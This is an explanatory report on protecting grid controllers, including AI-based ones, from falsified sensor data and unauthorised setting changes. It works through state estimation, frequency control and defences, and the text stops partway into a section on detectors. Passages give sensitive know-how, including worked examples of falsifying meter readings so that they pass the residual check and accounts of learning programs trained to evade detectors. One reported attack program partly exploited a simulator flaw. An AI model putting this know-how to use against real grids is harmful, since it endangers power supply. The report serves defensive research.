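# Protecting AI controllers of electricity grids against false sensor data and unauthorised operator changes

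## How a grid is kept in balance and where AI takes part

An electricity grid joins power plants, lines, substations and customers into one system. The companies that run it must match generation to consumption at every moment and keep each line below the load that would overheat it. They have long done this with automatic devices, central computers and human operators. Some now also use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to forecast, sometimes to advise, and in a few cases to issue commands. A learned controller is a control program whose decisions come from a model trained on data. Like any controller, it can do harm if someone falsifies its measurements or changes its settings without permission.

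### Supply, demand and frequency

The transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances, cannot store electricity. Production must therefore equal consumption at all times, as explained in *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland* by Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission grid operator. A mismatch changes the speed of the generators. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, describes an interconnected grid as a single large machine in which all generators turn in step. Frequency measures their speed, and the standard is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency falls if customers draw more than the plants supply, because the missing energy is taken from the generators' rotation, and rises if the plants supply too much. NERC compares frequency to the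 water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

Small deviations occur all the time, but large ones can damage equipment, trigger the automatic disconnection of power plants and consumers, and cause widespread outages.

Frequency settles at the same value throughout an interconnected grid, so a low reading in Zurich shows that there is a shortage somewhere in continental Europe, but not where. Each region therefore also meters the power crossing its borders and compares it with its scheduled trades. A central computer combines this difference with the frequency's deviation from its target to calculate the area control error, the number of megawatts by which the region is out of balance.

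Operators must also keep voltage within a safe range and every line within its thermal limit, because an overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody can direct one plant's output to one customer, because power spreads over the lines according to physical laws. When one line drops out, its load shifts to the others and may overload them in turn.

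### Controls that act in seconds, minutes and hours

Protective relays are the grid's fastest safeguard. A relay measures current and voltage at one piece of equipment and can open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when the values indicate a short circuit, without instruction from the control room. This protects the equipment but may unbalance the grid. For example, a relay that disconnects a large power plant leaves the rest of the grid short of power.

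At first, the energy stored in heavy rotating machines, called inertia, slows the fall in frequency. Solar panels and batteries do not add to it automatically, which is one reason Swissgrid plans to monitor inertia more closely. Within seconds, generators respond through primary control: each measures frequency on site and raises its output. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) describes this response as local control at the level of the device. In Switzerland, plants must deliver their full primary reserve within 30 seconds, and they do so without any signal from Swissgrid. Continental Europe holds 3,450 megawatts of this reserve in 2026. Measuring frequency locally also improves security, because a false frequency reading in a control centre does not reach these devices.

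Primary control stops a fall in frequency but leaves frequency off target. Automatic generation control, also called secondary control, is a central loop that adjusts power plants every few seconds to return frequency and power exchanges to their intended values and hold them there. Swissgrid sends its control signal every second, and plants have five minutes to deliver their full reserve.

If the shortage lasts longer than about 15 minutes, Swissgrid calls on tertiary reserves, which free the secondary reserves for the next event. Plants get at least two and a half minutes' notice before they have to start changing output, and then have ten minutes to reach the requested power.

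Operators deal with overloaded lines over minutes to hours. They can redispatch, having one plant produce less and another produce more, but producers charge for this flexibility. They can also reroute power by disconnecting or reconnecting a line, or by regrouping the connections inside a substation. Such switching costs almost nothing, but the number of possible combinations is enormous, and van der Sar and colleagues report that conventional optimisation methods struggle with it. This difficulty motivates much of the research on learned grid controllers.

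### From a sensor to a decision and back

Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies in several countries, sorts this technology into levels, with sensors and switches at the bottom, then local controllers, then supervisory systems. The equipment passes measurements up through the levels and commands down.

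In this invented example, a power line has a limit of 300 megawatts, and the meters at its two ends read 309 and 303. A small computer in each substation passes the reading to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects grid measurements and carries commands to equipment. The readings differ by 6 megawatts, but a line of this kind should lose only 4 as heat. State estimation, which calculates one consistent picture of the grid from many noisy measurements, gives 308 and 304 instead. Each reading differs from its estimate by 1 megawatt. Engineers call this difference the residual, and a large residual can mean that a meter is wrong.

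The estimate goes to the operator or program that decides what to do. Since the estimated flow of 308 megawatts exceeds the limit, the operator or program decides to lower plant A's output by 20 megawatts and raise plant B's by 20, which in this grid reduces the flow on the line by 10 megawatts. The command to plant A is a new setpoint, or target output, of 480 megawatts instead of 500. SCADA carries the setpoint to the plant's own controller, which adjusts the turbine, and the next measurements show whether the flow has dropped to 298 megawatts. Some commands are given by telephone, which is how control room staff at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, give directions for switching.

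The path offers many places to interfere, some through the data and some through the settings.

| Point on the path | Data that could be false | Settings that someone with access could change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and local controller | The reading itself | Calibration; the local setpoint |
| Communication links and SCADA | Readings and commands on their way | Alarm limits; manually entered values |
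| State estimation | The record of which lines are in service | The threshold for rejecting a reading |
| Decision by a program or a person | Forecasts and prices | Line limits; the objective; the model |
| Command to the device | The setpoint on its way | The setpoint at its origin |

False data injection is the replacement of true measurements or commands with false ones chosen by an intruder. In the example, an intruder could make the flow appear to be 284 megawatts. Someone with access to the settings could instead raise the limit from 300 to 320 megawatts and leave every measurement true. In either case, the program would do nothing and the line would overheat. A check that compares measurements with one another might expose the false reading, but it could not expose the changed limit.

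In computer security, authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Authorisation determines what an authenticated person or program may do. An employee who logs in properly and raises the limit to 320 passes authentication, so only a rule about who may change limits, and by how much, can stop the change. Authentication also cannot ensure that a reading is correct, because a wrongly calibrated sensor sends false readings that pass authentication.

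Many experimental grid controllers learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the program observes the state of a simulated grid, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It learns to make the sum of these rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 7.29. Developers choose what earns a reward, for instance keeping all lines below their limits. After training, the effect of that choice usually sits in the model's parameters, so changing the objective means retraining or replacing the model. A conventional optimiser typically keeps its objective as a setting that a person can edit. Access rules that protect settings but not the model file would therefore not stop someone from changing the objective by replacing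 the model.

### Random faults and chosen falsehoods

Grid operators have always had to deal with bad data. Meters drift, links fail, and a sensor may repeat the same value for hours. The usual remedy is redundancy. Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity and each is wrong in one hour out of a thousand, independently of the others. At least two will be wrong together in only about three hours out of a million, so a majority vote will nearly always give the right value. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. An intruder who controls a link that all three sensors share can change every reading to the same false value, and the vote will then accept it.

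The line in the earlier example shows the same difference. If one meter sticks at 200 megawatts while the other reads 303, the contradiction is obvious. If someone replaces the two readings with 284 and 280, the loss is exactly 4 megawatts and the readings fit together better than the true ones did. Measurements elsewhere in the grid might still expose the false readings, unless the intruder has altered those too.

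Learned controllers also have this problem and may make it worse. Developers can train a model on noisy data so that it tolerates random errors, but random errors rarely fall on the inputs where the model performs worst, and an attacker can search for those inputs. Researchers test for this with perturbations, which are changes to a controller's inputs while the grid stays the same. CISA likewise lists manipulation of AI systems and poor data quality as separate risks. Its guidance addresses poor data quality through better data management, and manipulation through secure development, careful integration and testing.

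Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs are wrong or conditions are unusual, while resilience means limiting a loss of performance and recovering from it. A controller that keeps the line at 298 megawatts despite a bad reading is robust. If the controller fails and operators restore safe flows by hand within ten minutes, the control room has shown resilience, even though the controller was not robust.

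### What AI does in grid operation today

Grid operators and utilities now use AI mostly for forecasting and analysis. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists forecasting the weather, predicting renewable output and grid losses, inspecting equipment and checking data. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that American utilities use it to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. Forecasts influence the decisions of the people and programs that control equipment, so a false forecast can cause harm even though it controls no equipment itself.

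At the next step, AI advises a human operator. TenneT's control room uses a tool named GridOptions, which proposes switching actions to relieve congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It offers a range of options with evidence for and against each, and humans make every decision and carry out every action. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed the set tasks, some with help, and their trust in AI was 69 out of 100. The test did not include cases in which the tool gave poor advice, so it does not show whether an operator would notice that a recommendation was based on false data, which is the most important question for security.

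Other operators are at an earlier stage. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) concluded in *Network Topology Optimisation* that switching advice of this kind will become essential to daily operation. It also found that existing programs are too slow for use within the day when they calculate alternating-current flows in full, and that their displays are poorly suited to a control room. In the United States, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI aids for operators with Amazon Web Services. A researcher at the laboratory wants these aids to "augment human oversight", according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Twelve European transmission operators have joined a research partnership named AI.grids, Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reported in June.

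Direct control, in which an AI system issues commands without a human approving each one, is rare in transmission grid control rooms. Viebahn and colleagues describe even advisory AI there as still in its infancy. Swissgrid runs one of the few systems that an operator has publicly described as controlling anything on its own, though operators elsewhere may run others they have not made public.

The Swiss system forecasts imbalances and activates tertiary reserves in advance, which reduces the need for more expensive secondary reserves. It began in May 2024 as an advisory tool. *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, which Steiner wrote for Swissgrid, reports that operators were sceptical and hardly used it, and that interns came into the control room to help raise usage. The system has run on autopilot since April 2025. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes the activation as fully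 automatic, with the human operator keeping an overview of the grid.

The published results come from the company itself. Swissgrid (2026) reported in January that activations of secondary energy fell by 22 percent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and credited the AI system with part of the drop. Better solar forecasts from market participants also helped, and 2024 had unusually extreme imbalances, so the drop cannot be attributed to AI alone.

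This system works on a scale of minutes and leaves second-by-second control to automatic generation control. If false data led it to expect a 200-megawatt shortage that did not exist (again an invented figure), it would call up 200 megawatts too many, and automatic generation control would have to remove the surplus. That correction works as long as the secondary reserve is large enough and automatic generation control's own measurements are correct.

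It is less clear how much AI is used at lower levels of the grid. According to CISA, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing, but its guidance covers all critical infrastructure, not just grids. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* describes the use of AI in the local networks that deliver power to homes as "baby steps". The German utility Stadtwerk am See and its research partners used data from an industrial estate to develop AI controllers for low-voltage lines, and tested them in simulation. According to the same article, many German distribution operators know little about the state of individual lines. An AI controller on such a network would need new sensors to work, and while those sensors remain few, there will be little other data to check their readings against.

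CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to limit the use of AI for active control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. Human review depends on records. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Investigators at such a utility would have trouble telling whether a problem came from a falsified input, an unauthorised change of settings or an ordinary mistake by the model.

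## False measurements that pass the control room's error check

Control rooms look for wrong readings mainly by comparing each reading with the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proves that an intruder who knows the layout of the grid and can change several readings together can make the control room's picture of the grid wrong by a chosen amount without changing the result of the error check. This result concerns ordinary control-room software, so it applies whether a person, a conventional program or a learned controller acts on that picture.

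### The estimate and its error check

A bus is a point where lines, power plants or customers join the grid. State estimation mostly calculates voltage angles, which express how far the alternating voltage at each bus is ahead of or behind that at a reference bus. In a simplified linear model, the power on a line equals the difference between the angles at its two ends divided by the line's reactance, a property that opposes alternating current. Engineers sometimes use this model because the full equations are slow to solve for a large grid, and Liu and colleagues used it in their proof.

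For a grid with m measurements and n unknown angles, the model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown angles and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table with a row for each measurement and a column for each unknown angle. Its entries depend only on the layout of the grid and the reactances of its lines.

A grid normally has more measurements than unknowns, so no set of angles fits every reading exactly. The weighted least-squares estimate, written x̂, is the set that fits best. It minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the values the model implies, after dividing each squared gap by the variance of that meter's error so that accurate meters count for more. The solution is

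x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a table with one divided by each variance along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The residual for all the readings is z − Hx̂. The software calculates its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and raises an alarm if the length exceeds a threshold. If meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared length, measured in units of the meters' error, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Operators can then set the threshold to give whatever rate of false alarms they accept. At a rate of 5 percent, a control room that ran one estimate a minute would get 72 false alarms a day, which limits how strict the test can be in practice.

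### An example with three buses

An invented grid has three buses, with a line between each pair. Each line has a reactance of 1 and one meter. The true flows, in thousands of megawatts, are 0.1 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.2 from bus 1 to bus 3 and 0.1 from bus 2 to bus 3. Bus 1 is the reference, so the unknowns are the angles at buses 2 and 3. Both routes from bus 1 to bus 3 must give the same total angle difference, and they do, because 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

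Suppose an intruder changes only the reading for line 1–3, from 0.2 to 0.3. The three readings are now inconsistent. The best fit puts the flows at about 0.133, 0.267 and 0.133, so each reading is off by about 0.033. The residual has a length of about 0.058. If the standard deviation of each meter's error is 0.01, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent is about 0.02, so the software raises an alarm.

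If the intruder also changes the reading for line 2–3 from 0.1 to 0.2, the contradiction disappears, because 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The residual is zero, but the estimated angle at bus 3 is wrong by 0.1.

| Readings | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Length of residual | Estimated angle at bus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| One false | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.058 | −0.267 |
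| Two false | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

### The proof

The same thing works in a grid of any size. Let c be a list of errors that the intruder wants to introduce into the angles, and let the intruder add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹ cancels the HᵀWH in front of c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. In the example, c leaves the angle at bus 2 alone and lowers the angle at bus 3 by 0.1, and Hc adds 0, 0.1 and 0.1 to the three readings.

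*Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) reaches the same conclusion by writing the residual as the readings multiplied by a fixed matrix. Multiplying any change of the form Hc by this matrix gives zero. Geometrically, the sets of readings that fit the model perfectly form a flat surface, and the residual measures the distance from it. The intruder moves the readings parallel to the surface, so that distance does not change.

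Lowering the threshold therefore does not help, because it would produce more alarms equally often for genuine and false readings. Power engineers had also developed methods for finding several related bad readings at once, but Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods first use the same residual test to decide whether any reading is bad.

### What the intruder must know and control

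The intruder needs to know H, which means knowing which lines are in service and their reactances. Power companies usually keep this information at control centres or other guarded sites, although Liu and colleagues note that an intruder can get part of it from maps and satellite photographs. The intruder must also be able to alter readings at the meters or on their way to the state estimator. The altered readings have to arrive together. In the three-bus grid, for example, the first false reading raises an alarm if it arrives without the second.

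The number of meters an attacker must control depends heavily on which ones they are. Liu and colleagues proved that any m − n + 1 meters are enough. In the example, that means any two meters. In a standard model grid with 300 buses, 1,122 measurements and 299 unknown angles, it means 824, which is more than almost any attacker could control.

In their simulations, an intruder who can choose which meters to corrupt needs far fewer of them. In each of five model grids, with 9 to 300 buses, four well-chosen meters were enough to introduce some error. Introducing a particular error into one chosen angle of the 300-bus grid, without disturbing the others, took ten meters or fewer in most cases and always fewer than 40. Doing so for ten angles took up to 140. So few meters are enough because most buses connect to only a few others, so a change in one angle affects few readings.

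An intruder with access to a random set of meters does worse. With 30 percent of the meters, the chance that the intruder could make an undetectable change was about 60 percent in the 300-bus grid and 10 percent in a 118-bus grid. These figures suggest that having more meters does not by itself make a large grid safer.

### Whether it would work on a real grid

Real grids follow nonlinear equations. When the residual test uses these equations, it compares the readings with h(x), a set of nonlinear functions, instead of Hx. An undetectable change still exists. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) gives it as a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). The attacker's task is harder in this case because the change depends on the grid's present state as well as its layout.

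In laboratory experiments for *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and Sandberg (2010) used a model grid with 14 substations and 27 buses to test the kind of software that control rooms use. They concluded that the usual checks may catch basic attacks but can fail against an intelligent attacker.

Secrecy of the network data is a more serious obstacle, but an intruder may be able to learn what is needed from past measurements. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) examines this possibility for the linear model. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extended this to the nonlinear equations in simulations of six model grids with 14 to 200 buses. They trained a neural network on 1,440 past sets of measurements from each grid. They gave it the general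 form of the power-flow equations, which is the same for every grid, but no data on the particular lines.

Xiao and Weng set the residual test to pass 95 percent of genuine data. It also passed 95.1 percent of the falsified data when the falsifications were the standard size, 97.0 percent when they were a tenth as large, and 92.4 percent when they were three times as large. An alarm was therefore almost no evidence of falsification at the standard size, and only slightly stronger evidence at the largest. An error check trained on data did no better, passing between 94.6 and 98.4 percent of the falsified data.

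Fewer of the method's falsifications passed when the network had less past data to learn from, and in the 14-bus grid the success rate dropped sharply when the intruder could reach too few meters. The need to reach many meters at once therefore remains the main practical obstacle to such an attack. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) also notes that the attack generally takes a high level of coordination, but that the structure of a grid sometimes lets an intruder succeed with only a few meters.

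Other information in the control room may also reveal the intruder. Ran and Ma, in *An Extended False Data Injection Attack Via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that demand normally stays within a predictable range, and that a reading outside it may make operators suspicious. In the three-bus example, the true readings imply a demand of 0.3 at bus 3, and the false ones imply 0.5. An operator with a demand forecast would probably question a sudden rise of two thirds. A smaller falsification could pass as ordinary variation, so this check limits how far an intruder can falsify the readings but doesn't prevent it entirely.

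Evidence from real events is weaker. Xiao and Weng cite the Stuxnet and Triton malware to show that such intrusions are feasible, but Stuxnet struck a uranium enrichment plant and Triton the safety system of a petrochemical plant. These attacks show that intruders can reach industrial controllers, but not that anyone has deceived a power grid's state estimator.

### Protecting some of the meters

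A grid operator needs to protect only as many measurements as there are unknown angles, provided the measurements are independent, meaning that they could determine all the angles by themselves. An intruder who cannot change those readings cannot change the estimated angles without contradicting them. In the three-bus grid, securing the meters on lines 1–2 and 1–3 is enough, because any significant change to the reading for line 2–3 then produces a residual.

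In the model grids that Liu and colleagues used, this rule means protecting 117 of 490 measurements on the 118-bus grid and 299 of 1,122 on the 300-bus grid, or roughly a quarter in each case. Much of the later research looks for cheaper choices. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), early studies found suitable sets by brute force, and later work looked for the best subset that a limited budget could cover. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) proposes protecting only the angles that matter most to the operator. *Protection Against Graph-Based False Data Injection Attacks on Power Systems* (2023) selects a minimal set of measurements to protect against one class of attack, and calls for further research on defending against a broader range.

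Cost is the main difficulty. Protection usually means tamper-proof devices and encrypted links, and Chen and colleagues describe the capital cost of such upgrades as high. A protected set of meters can also become insufficient when operators switch lines. Suppose line 1–3 in the example goes out of service. Its secure meter now reads zero whatever the angles are, so only the unprotected meter on line 2–3 gives information about bus 3. An intruder could set that reading to any value without producing a residual. Operators who often reroute power, or let a program do it, would need to check the protected set for every layout they use.

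Another option is to measure some angles directly. Phasor measurement units record voltage angles at different places against a shared, very precise clock. A unit at bus 3 would report the true angle of −0.2, which conflicts with the −0.3 that the two false readings imply. If the estimate weights this reading the same as the others, the residual rises from zero to about 0.077, well above the threshold.

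These units add to the capital cost, and they protect the estimate only if their own data are genuine. *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) considers the conditions under which false data from phasor measurement units could also go unnoticed. Adding such units is therefore best seen as one way to build a protected set, and the units themselves still need protection.

### Changing the lines so that the intruder's knowledge expires

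Moving-target defence uses devices that some grids have on their lines to adjust reactance, normally to steer the flow of power. The operator changes a few reactances from time to time, which also changes H, so a falsification that matched the old H may not match the new one.

To expose false readings, the operator has to change the right lines by a large enough amount. In the three-bus grid, suppose the operator lowers the reactance of line 2–3 from 1 to 0.8, and the intruder, unaware of this, again adds 0.1 to the readings for lines 1–3 and 2–3. The length of the residual rises from zero to about 0.012, which is still below the threshold of 0.02. If the operator instead halves the reactance to 0.5, the residual grows to 0.033 and the software raises an alarm. Changing line 1–2 would not expose these false readings, because they do not involve that line.

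Larger changes to line settings cost money because they push power onto different routes and may force cheaper plants to produce less. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulation, using false data designed to pass both the residual test and a trained detector. In a 14-bus grid, line changes alone exposed more than 99 percent of the falsifications but raised generation costs by 1.6 percent. A group of ten trained detectors alone caught 94.2 percent. Combining the detectors with smaller line changes kept the detection rate above 99 percent and reduced the extra cost to 0.1 percent. According to Chen and colleagues, changing the line settings every few hours should be enough, because an intruder needs time to learn the new ones.

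That advantage weakens if the settings follow a pattern. Xiao and Weng noted in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (October 2026) that most existing methods calculate a single plan for each operating condition, so similar conditions produce similar settings. They trained a generative model to propose several good plans so that the operator can pick one at random. In a simulated 118-bus grid, against an intruder who knew only the old reactances, their method detected 98.54 percent of falsifications at an extra cost of $1,700 an hour. An older optimisation method detected 95.69 percent at $5,300 an hour. Even $1,700 an hour would come to about $15 million a year if the operator ran the defence continuously.

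Xiao and Weng then simulated an intruder who kept recording measurements after the lines had changed. Detection fell as the recordings accumulated. It fell fastest with the older method and more slowly when the operator chose plans at random.

The approach also depends on conditions that many grids may not meet. Xiao and Weng placed adjustable devices on about a fifth of all lines and allowed changes of up to half of a line's reactance. Chen and colleagues treat the cost of the devices as negligible because they assume the grid already has them. The defence relies on keeping the new reactances secret, but the state estimator needs them to work, so an intruder who can read the control room's network model would learn them.

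### What a false estimate does to a controller

*Co-simulation for Cyber Security Analysis* (2017) describes how the estimate is used in optimal power flow, which calculates how much each plant should produce, and in contingency analysis, which checks whether the grid could withstand losing a line or a plant. Liu and colleagues warned that these calculations rely on almost perfect detection of large errors, and could amplify a false estimate until it led to a blackout. They did not simulate this, and called for more research on the consequences.

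The effect of an error depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose line 1–3 in the three-bus grid has a limit of 0.25, or 250 megawatts. If its true flow is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.3, a controller will move production elsewhere to relieve an overload that does not exist, which wastes money. If the true flow is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.2, the error hides a real overload, as in the earlier example of the 300-megawatt line.

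Feedback may not correct the mistake. If a controller responds to the false overload by reducing the flow by 0.05, and the intruder keeps adding the same amount to the reading, the false reading also falls by 0.05, so the command appears to have worked as intended.

This holds for any controller that relies on the estimate. A conventional optimiser would calculate the best action for the wrong grid state, and a learned controller would choose the action it was trained to take in that state. Training on noisy data offers little protection, because the false estimate can describe an ordinary grid state that differs from the present one. Perturbations that exploit weaknesses in a particular model are a separate problem, since a false estimate would cause even a controller without such weaknesses to act wrongly.

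Protective relays and primary control, which measure locally, can limit the damage but not prevent it. If the overloaded line 1–3 sagged into a tree, a relay would disconnect it, and all the power from bus 1 would flow through line 1–2. With true flows of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the load on that line would rise from 100 to 400 megawatts. The control room would have had no warning of the strain on the grid.

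## False frequency readings and the detectors built to catch them

Automatic generation control, the central balancing loop, relies on far fewer measurements than state estimation and is easier to manipulate with false data. For each region, it uses only the grid's frequency and the power flowing to and from neighbouring regions. Almost all the evidence on attacks against this loop comes from simulation.

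### What one false reading does

North American operators calculate the area control error (ACE) with a formula set out in NERC's *White Paper on the Calculation of Reporting ACE* (2015). Its main part is

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B(actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the net power flowing from the region to its neighbours. B is the frequency bias, roughly how strongly the region's output responds to a change in frequency. NERC's *Standard BAL-001-2* (2013) expresses B as a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. The full formula also corrects for known meter errors and, in western North America, for accumulated time error.

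Take an invented region with a B of −100 megawatts per 0.1 hertz. Its interchange is on schedule and the true frequency is 60.00 hertz, so its ACE is zero. Someone then changes the frequency reading to 59.95 hertz:

ACE = 0 − 10 × (−100) × (59.95 − 60.00) = −50 megawatts

A negative area control error (ACE) indicates that the region is producing too little power, so automatic generation control signals the plants to add an unneeded 50 megawatts.

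In a large interconnected grid, an extra 50 megawatts barely changes the frequency, and nearly all of it flows to the neighbours. If the false reading stays at 59.95 hertz, the ACE soon becomes 50 − 50 = 0, and the region appears balanced in the control room although it is exporting 50 megawatts more than it agreed to. On an isolated grid, the surplus could not flow to neighbours and would raise the frequency instead. If the intruder kept subtracting 0.05 hertz from the true frequency, the plants would push the true frequency up to 60.05 hertz, at which point the meter would show 60.00.

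Most grids could absorb an error of this size. The danger comes from larger errors, errors that change over time, and errors in a region already short of reserves.

### Why this loop is exposed

State estimation has more readings than unknowns, so its software can check the readings against one another. The ACE formula has no extra readings to check against, so it gives a valid result for any frequency and interchange values and cannot show when one of them is false.

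Checking a reading requires information from outside the formula. Shereen, Kazari and Dán point out in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control* that an operator can verify frequency against readings from elsewhere in the region. They expect measurements of power flows on lines between regions to be harder to protect because more meters are involved.

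Frequent scanning adds to the controller's exposure to false readings because no person can review each new value. A 2016 draft of NERC's *BAL-005-1* set a maximum of six seconds between scans. The controller also adds up the error over time, so a small false reading that persists can change plants' output as much as a large, brief one.

The reliability standards for this calculation mostly guard against equipment failure. NERC's *BAL-005-1* requires frequency meters that are accurate to 0.001 hertz and available 99.95 percent of the year. FERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator, also approved a requirement that the system calculating ACE be available 99.5 percent of the year. An older version of the rules, WECC's *Standard BAL-005-0b*, called for a second, independent frequency meter that takes over automatically when the first one fails. The false reading in the example is wrong by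 50 times the permitted error, but a meter that reports a plausible 59.95 hertz does not appear to have failed, so the second meter would help only if software continuously compared the two.

### Programs that learned to disturb frequency control

Several research groups have trained reinforcement learning programs to attack simulated frequency controls so that they can find weaknesses before a real intruder does. Their results depend heavily on how much information they give the program.

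*On the Use of Reinforcement Learning for Attacking and Defending Load Frequency Control* (Mohamed and Kundur, 2023) describes a program trained to attack a simulated microgrid, a small local grid, based on one of 2.5 megavolt-amperes in rural Ontario. The program started with no knowledge of the microgrid and could observe only its frequency and how fast the frequency was changing. It could falsify one signal, such as the frequency reading sent to the control centre, and it earned rewards for making a protective relay disconnect the generator. Each attempt lasted at most 15 seconds.

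The program learned to trip the relay on a simplified model, and it also succeeded in detailed simulations of two microgrids with different characteristics. A program that could switch loads on and off but not alter data also tripped the relay. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would first need to study how the grid oscillates, but these results suggest that this may be unnecessary. The program's attacks were slower than an attack calculated with full knowledge of the grid. Microgrids are easier to disturb than national grids because they have little inertia, so the speed of these attacks is weak evidence of how quickly they would work on a large interconnected system.

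Shereen and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm instead assumed an attacker who knew the grid model and the detectors in use, could read every measurement, and could falsify both frequency and power flows in all three regions of a simulated grid. The control loop ran every two seconds. The attacking program was trained on 80,000 runs of five minutes each. It was rewarded for pushing the frequency away from 60 hertz and penalised for results that the detectors rated as suspicious.

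An attack program built without regard to the detectors caused an average peak deviation of 0.79 hertz, compared with 0.14 hertz in runs without an attack. For a program built to avoid two detectors at once, the figure was 0.24 hertz, so the need to avoid both removed most of the attack's effect. Programs built to avoid only one detector caused larger deviations, with single runs reaching about 0.6 hertz, which Shereen and colleagues describe as above the security limit in many applications.

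Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and smart inverters can respond to frequency on their own. Someone with remote access could change how they respond. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) simulated such changes on a ten-bus version of the New England grid in *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues, 2024). In the simulation, a program could alter the response setting of one inverter at a time over five seconds, just after a disturbance.

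The inverter's location mattered greatly. Always altering the most influential inverter gave a disturbance score of 584, while altering the least influential had almost no effect. Three separately trained programs scored 584, 590 and 1,085, but the highest score is unreliable because that program partly exploited a numerical flaw in the simulator. Prasad and colleagues thought the programs' actions were simple enough to detect easily in practice. The more useful finding is that a few inverters accounted for most of the risk, so an operator can protect those first.

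Frequency control also interacts with other automatic loops. Some large grids use phasor measurements from distant places to damp slow swings of power between regions. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) calculated the worst hidden attack on simulated grids with 39 and 118 buses, and checked the model's normal behaviour against laboratory hardware. An attacker with access to both the damping loop and automatic generation control reached a frequency deviation of 0.5 hertz more than twice as fast as one with access only to automatic generation control. A detector that monitors only the ACE would not cover the damping loop.

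### A learned controller trained to withstand false data

*DRL2FC* (Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou, 2024) also uses reinforcement learning, to train a controller that replaces the usual calculation in automatic generation control. The controller receives the frequency and interchange deviations and chooses the commands for the plants. Its penalty at each step is the sum, over all regions, of the squared frequency deviation (weighted by the frequency bias) and the squared interchange deviation. The training simulation included attacks, so the controller could learn which responses to false data kept the penalty low.

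Researchers compared DRL2FC with three conventional controllers on a simulated two-region grid. One test combined a change in demand in one region with a false frequency reading in the other. Another falsified the interchange readings of both regions, and the third combined a change in demand with a gradually increasing error injected into a control command. DRL2FC performed about as well as the conventional controllers when only demand changed, but under false data, only DRL2FC returned the frequency to its target.

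This evidence is promising but limited. The paper is two pages long and plots only the first of the three tests. None of the attacks adapted to the controller, and the KTH results suggest that an attacker who trains against a particular defence does much better than one who doesn't.

It is also unclear what the controller uses to recognise a false reading. In the first test, the two regions' frequencies would disagree, and it may have learned to respond to that disagreement. An intruder who altered both frequencies in the same way would remove this clue. A controller that learned simply to discount low readings would be dangerous, because it would respond too weakly to a real shortage.

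### Detectors that predict the measurements

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the ACE exceeds a threshold. It is weak against a lasting false reading because, as the example shows, the loop itself brings the ACE back to zero.

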